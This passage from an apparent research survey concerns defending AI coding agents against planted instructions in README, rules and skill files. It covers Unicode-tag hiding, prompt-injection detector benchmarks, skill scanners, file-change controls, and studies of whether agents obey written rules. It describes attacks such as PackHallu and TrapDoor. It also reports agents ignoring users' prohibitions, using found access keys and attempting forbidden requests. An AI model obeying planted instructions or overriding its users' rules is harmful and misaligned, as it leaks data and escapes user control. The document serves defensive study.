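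Other details make the result harder to interpret:

- The benchmark puts some instructions in linked documents, and the paper doesn't specify whether the participants received any of those. Someone who read only the README could not have found them.
- The paper doesn't report a comparison group that read the original documents, so it is unclear whether the planted lines attracted more comments about odd phrasing than ordinary ones did.
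- The example comments don't always fit their categories. Under "detected attack phrases", the paper lists a remark about what looks like an ordinary contact address, and a complaint about an unexplained parameter appears in two categories.

None of this changes the count of zero, but the less definite categories deserve little weight.

READMEs also differ from rules files in ways that could make a planted line easier or harder to detect. A README is written for people, so a request to send a private file somewhere has to look like a step a person might take. A rules file is written for an agent, and a reviewer might accept an odd request because she assumes the agent needs it. But a README usually has far more text for a planted line to blend into than a short rules file does. The participants also had no responsibility for the projects, whereas a maintainer knows which servers and tools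 her team uses.

### Text that looks routine

The instructions in this study were hidden only in the sense that they resembled the text around them, although Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* calls them "hidden". No display setting would have helped the 15 participants, because the whole instruction was already on the screen. By contrast, software can reveal tag characters or flag a foreign letter in a web address without judging what the text means.

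To judge a visible line, a reviewer needs information that isn't in the file, such as who owns the address that receives build logs. The person who added the line could explain it, unless she copied it from a template without knowing its purpose.

AI reviewers also miss flaws in code that is fully visible. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight review agents on 265 real code changes, each with a known vulnerability. The best agent found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities and the worst found 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23. In most of the misses, the agent reported some problem in the right file but misdiagnosed the flaw. The researchers ran each review once, and they tested code rather than instruction files. The study has no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

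These results suggest that finding the right place to look is only part of a review. A warning on AGENTS.md might draw a reviewer's attention to the file, but she would still have to recognise the harmful line.

No published experiment appears to have tested human review of rules files, AGENTS.md or skills. Kao and colleagues want to repeat their study with participants who know they are looking for suspicious instructions. That test would be more useful if it included some clean files, because a reviewer who rejects every instruction to run a script would catch every attack but also reject instructions the team needs.

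## Tests of scanners, and controls on agent files

A short program can find characters that are invisible to a human reviewer. A planted line in plain English is much harder for software to detect, because detection depends on the line's purpose. Teams can also control who changes an instruction file and when, but researchers have measured hardly any of these controls.

### Searching for invisible characters

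In May 2026, a marketplace for Claude Code plugins added an automatic character check. Its existing check of every file's structure read the parsed fields, not the individual characters. In *The Unicode Layer Your Validator Can't See*, Longshore describes the new script, which has 317 lines and uses only Python's standard library.

A check like this has four steps:

1. The program decodes the stored file into characters and notes the line and column of each one. It should do this before any other software cleans up the text, because cleaning can destroy the evidence, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns.
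2. It compares each character's number with a list of ranges.
3. It looks at the neighbouring characters for a legitimate use, such as an emoji or a word in a script that needs invisible joiners.
4. It reports whatever remains, or blocks the change. Longshore's script prints each invisible character as a visible code within the surrounding text, so a reviewer can see what the editor hides.

| Characters | Unicode numbers | Legitimate use | Longshore's default |
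|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Block |
| Bidirectional controls | U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Mixing left-to-right and right-to-left text | Block |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B to U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Combined emoji, words in some scripts, a marker at the very start of a file | Warn |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Emoji styles | Not on its lists |
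| Look-alike letters | Cyrillic, Greek, Armenian and Cherokee letters | Ordinary text in those scripts | Warn, but only in web addresses, install commands and the language labels of code blocks |

Some flag emoji need tag characters, and a Hebrew project may need bidirectional controls, so Longshore goes too far in writing that neither has a legitimate use in agent files. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that other invisible characters guide line breaks and letter shapes.

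A more exact script would accept tag characters only where they complete one of the three flags, and a variation selector only if it stands alone after the character it modifies. Johann Rehberger's scanner, described by Embrace The Red, instead counts tag characters and gives a high rating to any unbroken run of more than ten, or to more than 100 scattered through a file. A flag needs only six, so a single flag doesn't get that rating. Counting is easier to program, but it doesn't check whether the characters form a flag.

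False alarms were rare in the marketplace. Longshore's script scanned 4,776 files, found nothing to block and gave eight warnings, all about one file whose author used a zero-width space to fix how a code block was displayed. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* examined the five skills that an invisible-character scanner, apparently Rehberger's, rated most suspicious. Four contained ordinary emoji with variation selectors, and the fifth had no invisible characters in its SKILL.md.

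Nobody has tested these scripts on a large set of files with real hidden messages, so their miss rates are harder to estimate. Longshore tested his on six small files made for the purpose. He wrote it in response to TrapDoor, the malware campaign that altered rules files, and says the campaign hid its text in tag characters. Other accounts describe zero-width characters. If those accounts are right, his script would by default have warned about the files but not blocked them. A team that copies the script should add a rule for variation selectors, which can also carry a hidden message.

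The Unicode Consortium's formal standard on deceptive text in code, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), advises against forbidding bidirectional controls. It recommends tools that remove unnecessary controls and insert the correct ones, and suggests that maintainers worried about deception require everyone to use such a tool. The code should then display correctly even in a review tool with no protection of its own.

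The standard also shows that searching for the nine controls used in Trojan Source isn't enough. In one C++ example, quoted text that looks empty contains a right-to-left mark, which isn't among the nine, so the program prints the opposite of what a reader would expect. In another example, which has no invisible characters, a loop appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet but never runs, because two Hebrew letters swap places on the screen. The Consortium wrote this advice for designers of programming languages and makers of programming tools, so a team has to adapt it to instruction files. A team that writes only in English can reject all of these characters.

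### Five detectors and 200 rules files

A character search does not detect a planted instruction written in visible English. Wang and colleagues, who built the PackHallu attack on package names, tested whether detectors that analyze meaning could find their planted text. They collected 100 clean rules files from public repositories and made a poisoned copy of each by inserting a PackHallu text at the beginning. They ran five existing prompt-injection detectors on all 200 files.

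| Detector | How it decides | Poisoned files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | A small classifier trained on examples of prompt injection | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | A small classifier from Meta | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | Flags a file if it stops a model from repeating a secret key | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-5 whether the text contains an injection | 20% | 34% |
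| PIShield | Examines the internal activity of a Llama 3.1 model as it reads the file | 21% | 11% |

PromptArmor missed the fewest poisoned files but flagged a third of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the fact that rules files consist of instructions to an AI system. Many clean files also sound insistent because they mark some rules as mandatory. DataSentinel probably has a similar problem, because it looks for text that distracts a model from its task, and a long list of harmless coding rules may do that.

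Classifiers can also miss malicious text, for a related reason. Many familiar injections contradict the text around them or tell the model to ignore it. PackHallu's text reads like a notice that a project has moved to another package, so a classifier that has learned to spot the familiar kind may miss it. Wang and colleagues' search rewarded only wordings that got an agent to use the package, so an attacker who also aimed to fool detectors might do better.

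The benchmark is small and covers a single type of attack. If all 100 poisoned files contain the same planted text, as the description suggests, ProtectAI-DeBERTa's 100 misses are the same failure repeated. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. PIShield flagged 11 of the 100 clean files, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

### What the false alarms would cost

Half the files in the benchmark were poisoned, which makes an alert look more reliable than it would be in practice. In the test, 79 of PIShield's 90 alerts were correct (88%). Suppose instead that a website scans 10,000 rules files and that 1% of them are poisoned:

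- PIShield catches 79 of the 100 poisoned files and misses 21.
- It also flags 11% of the 9,900 clean files, which is 1,089 false alarms.
- Of its 1,168 alerts, 79 are real, or about 7%.

Someone would therefore have to examine about 15 files to find a poisoned one. PromptGuard would produce fewer alerts, and about 10% of them would be real, but it would miss 46 of the 100 poisoned files. PromptArmor would catch 80 of the poisoned files, but only about 2% of its alerts would be real.

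The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many public rules files are poisoned. If the true figure were one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of PIShield's alerts would be real. The closest measurement is from Snyk, which confirmed that 1.9% of the skills in an open marketplace were malicious. The rate is probably lower in most established projects.

This arithmetic matters most to a site that scans everything. A team that imports 20 rules files a year would get about two false alarms from PIShield and could easily check them by hand. Missed files would be the greater worry for that team, because it might trust a file more after the detector had passed it.

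### Scanners for skills

Scanners have more to examine in a skill, which often includes scripts as well as text. The results show a similar trade-off. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. With its default settings, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. Adding an optional language model made both results worse, with 68 malicious skills caught and 40 harmless ones flagged. The model, Qwen3 8B, was fairly small, and a larger one might have helped.

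They also built their own scanner, which runs each skill in a sandbox and gives a model a record of what happened. It caught 68 malicious skills and flagged only five harmless ones. Most of the improvement over reading the skill alone came from the observed behaviour. The result is promising, but the researchers were testing their own tool, which they had tuned on other skills from the same collection. Even at these rates, if 1% of skills were malicious, only about 9% of its alerts would be real.

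Good results on familiar data may not carry over to new sources. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined public collections into a benchmark of 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 were malicious. They trained three simple text detectors. The best scored 0.932 out of 1 when the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, but 0.665 when the test skills came from sources not used in training. It caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the new sources but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Among the ready-made scanners, those with few false alarms caught only a small share of the attacks.

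Different scanners also flag different skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the skills.sh marketplace. Only 33 skills were flagged by all five, another 168 by four, 540 by three and 1,629 by two. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners don't all look for the same problems. But a marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any one scanner would block many more than a marketplace that required scanners to agree.

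ramimac.me shows what some of the false alarms look like. The author took the five highest-rated skills from each of eight scanners, and none of the 40 results was malicious. Many were security tools, which set off alarms because they contained descriptions of attacks. AI agents made these judgements, so a few could be wrong, and the author had turned off the scanners' language models. In tests reported by *SkillSentry* (2026), attackers could evade some skill scanners, while another caught every attack but flagged at least 80% of harmless skills.

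Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise marketplaces to hold back skills with critical warnings until a person has reviewed them. Their company, Snyk, makes a scanner, so it has an interest in this advice. At the rate of critical warnings found on ClawHub, the policy would hold back about one skill in seven, mostly for problems that Snyk hadn't confirmed as malicious.

### Controlling who changes the files

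Teams can check who added a line, or whether it has changed, without deciding whether it is malicious. The table compares six controls of this kind. The last column covers only the studies cited here.

| Control | Attack it can stop | What it leaves open | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for agent files | A stranger's change that nobody responsible has approved | The owner may miss the planted line | No |
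| Separate review of changes to them | A planted file in the middle of a large change | The reviewer may miss it anyway | No |
| Pinned versions and hashes | A skill or library that turns malicious after approval | Anything malicious from the start | No |
| Signed templates | An altered copy of a trusted template | A malicious or compromised author | No |
| Alerts when a build or agent edits them | A library that writes AGENTS.md | A planted file that came with the project | Only a related tool |
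| Not starting agents in download folders | An instruction file saved there by a web page | Poisoned files in real projects | Only how often people do it |

Code hosts such as GitHub let a project require a particular person's approval for changes to particular files. This requirement would have helped in Li and colleagues' demonstration, in which another step merged whatever Codex approved. But it would have come too late to protect the reviewing agent, which had already loaded the attacker's file from the proposed change. A project that uses agents as reviewers therefore also needs to have them load instruction files from the approved version of the project.

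Assigning an owner to the rules file adds little in a project with only one maintainer, as most of the repositories in Sun and colleagues' study were. Reviewing the file separately could still help that maintainer, because it usually arrives as part of a bulk change. How much it would help is unknown. In Kao and colleagues' study, none of the readers identified a planted instruction, even with nothing else to distract them.

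A pin fixes the exact version of a library or skill. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one invisible character does. A user could have compared the hashes of Rehberger's altered skill and OpenAI's original and noticed the difference at once. Pinning works against NVIDIA's attack only if the team had already pinned a clean version of the library.

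A pin also can't control text that a skill downloads while it runs, such as the Moltbook skill's updates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that developers put everything a skill needs in the package and leave updates to the marketplace.

A digital signature shows who published a template and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures would let a developer safely download a well-known template from an unfamiliar site. Adapting the template to a project invalidates the signature, so the team would then need to sign its own version or record a new hash after each approved edit.

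Alerts about changes to agent files are useful against attacks that write the file after a developer has checked the project. The AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's article recommends them, along with exact version pins and security software that protects AGENTS.md from tampering. But legitimate tools, including coding agents and the Next.js server, also edit these files, so an alert would be more useful if it showed the changed lines and the program that changed them.

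An alert may also arrive after the agent has read the file. A stronger control holds every change until the user accepts it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that does this. In eight of 11 test tasks where a command had a hidden side effect, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent accepted the change as part of its task, but YoloFS still held it for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed less input from the user.

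YoloFS would presumably hold back a new AGENTS.md in the same way, so the file couldn't affect later sessions unless the user accepted it. But an agent that could see the held changes might still read the file during the current session, and the user would still have to recognise the problem when reviewing the changes.

Keeping agents out of download folders takes almost no effort and blocks the route that Forever described. Its figures show how often people take the risk, but they don't measure how many attacks the advice would prevent. The advice also covers only the folder where a session starts. In Li and colleagues' website demonstration, Claude Code started in an ordinary project and found the planted skill after unpacking an archive elsewhere.

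### Prohibitions that agents don't follow

Adding a rule to CLAUDE.md, such as "never install a package without asking", is not a reliable defense. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration", so a model can ignore the team's prohibition just as it can ignore an attacker's instruction.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 56 of the reports, the agent hadn't followed an instruction from the user, whether in CLAUDE.md or elsewhere. In 38 of these cases, the agent ignored the instruction. One agent said, "I get focused on solving the problem and skip the step of ..." In 28 cases, including some of the 38, the agent's software had dropped the instruction from the model's input when it shortened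 a long session. The model no longer had the instruction, so a more obedient one wouldn't have helped.

People post such reports when something goes wrong, so they can't show how often it happens. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured compliance in ordinary work. They turned instructions from real projects' files into small programs that check an agent's commits. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into ones they followed consistently and ones they never followed. The method can only check what appears in a commit, so it can't detect whether an agent obeyed a rule against reading password files, for example.

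Rules that require an agent to hold back may be especially weak. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on projects' rules about AI-written contributions. Compliance with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, varied by agent. Compliance with the two types of rule that required restraint was 0% for every agent. The main reason may be that agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Their software loads AGENTS.md automatically, but not these policy files. For one of the two types, however, compliance stayed at zero even when the researchers added reminders.

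A developer may not find out that an agent has broken a rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it. A team needs other software, such as a hook or an automated test, to check.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compares a written rule with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests without using a model. The study gave three agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as using an access key left in the project or calling a service marked as off limits. Behind the gate, the agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs (three without the rules file and two with it), and the gate blocked every attempt. With no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs.

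The study can't show whether the rules file made the agents behave better, because a script error left the gate on in these tests both for runs with the rules file and for runs with no file. One result suggests the file may have had some influence. Without it, OpenCode used an access key it had found in all five runs of one test. With it, OpenCode tried a forbidden request with a key only once, and the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, as the author acknowledges. A written rule may well make mistakes rarer, but the gate worked whether or not the agent had read the rule.

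Developers can build a simple gate in Claude Code with a hook, which Anthropic says can block a command before it runs. The vendor or an administrator also has to protect the settings that define the hook, or the agent may change them.

A hook that only searches commands for forbidden words gives weak protection. Many different commands can delete the same file, and a harmless-looking command can run a script that does anything. In 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a filter failed because it checked a command's wording and not its effect. A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting which files and networks the agent can reach, but 41 reports involved a sandbox that was too strict for legitimate work or allowed too much within its limits. People tend to turn a sandbox off when it keeps blocking ordinary tests and builds.
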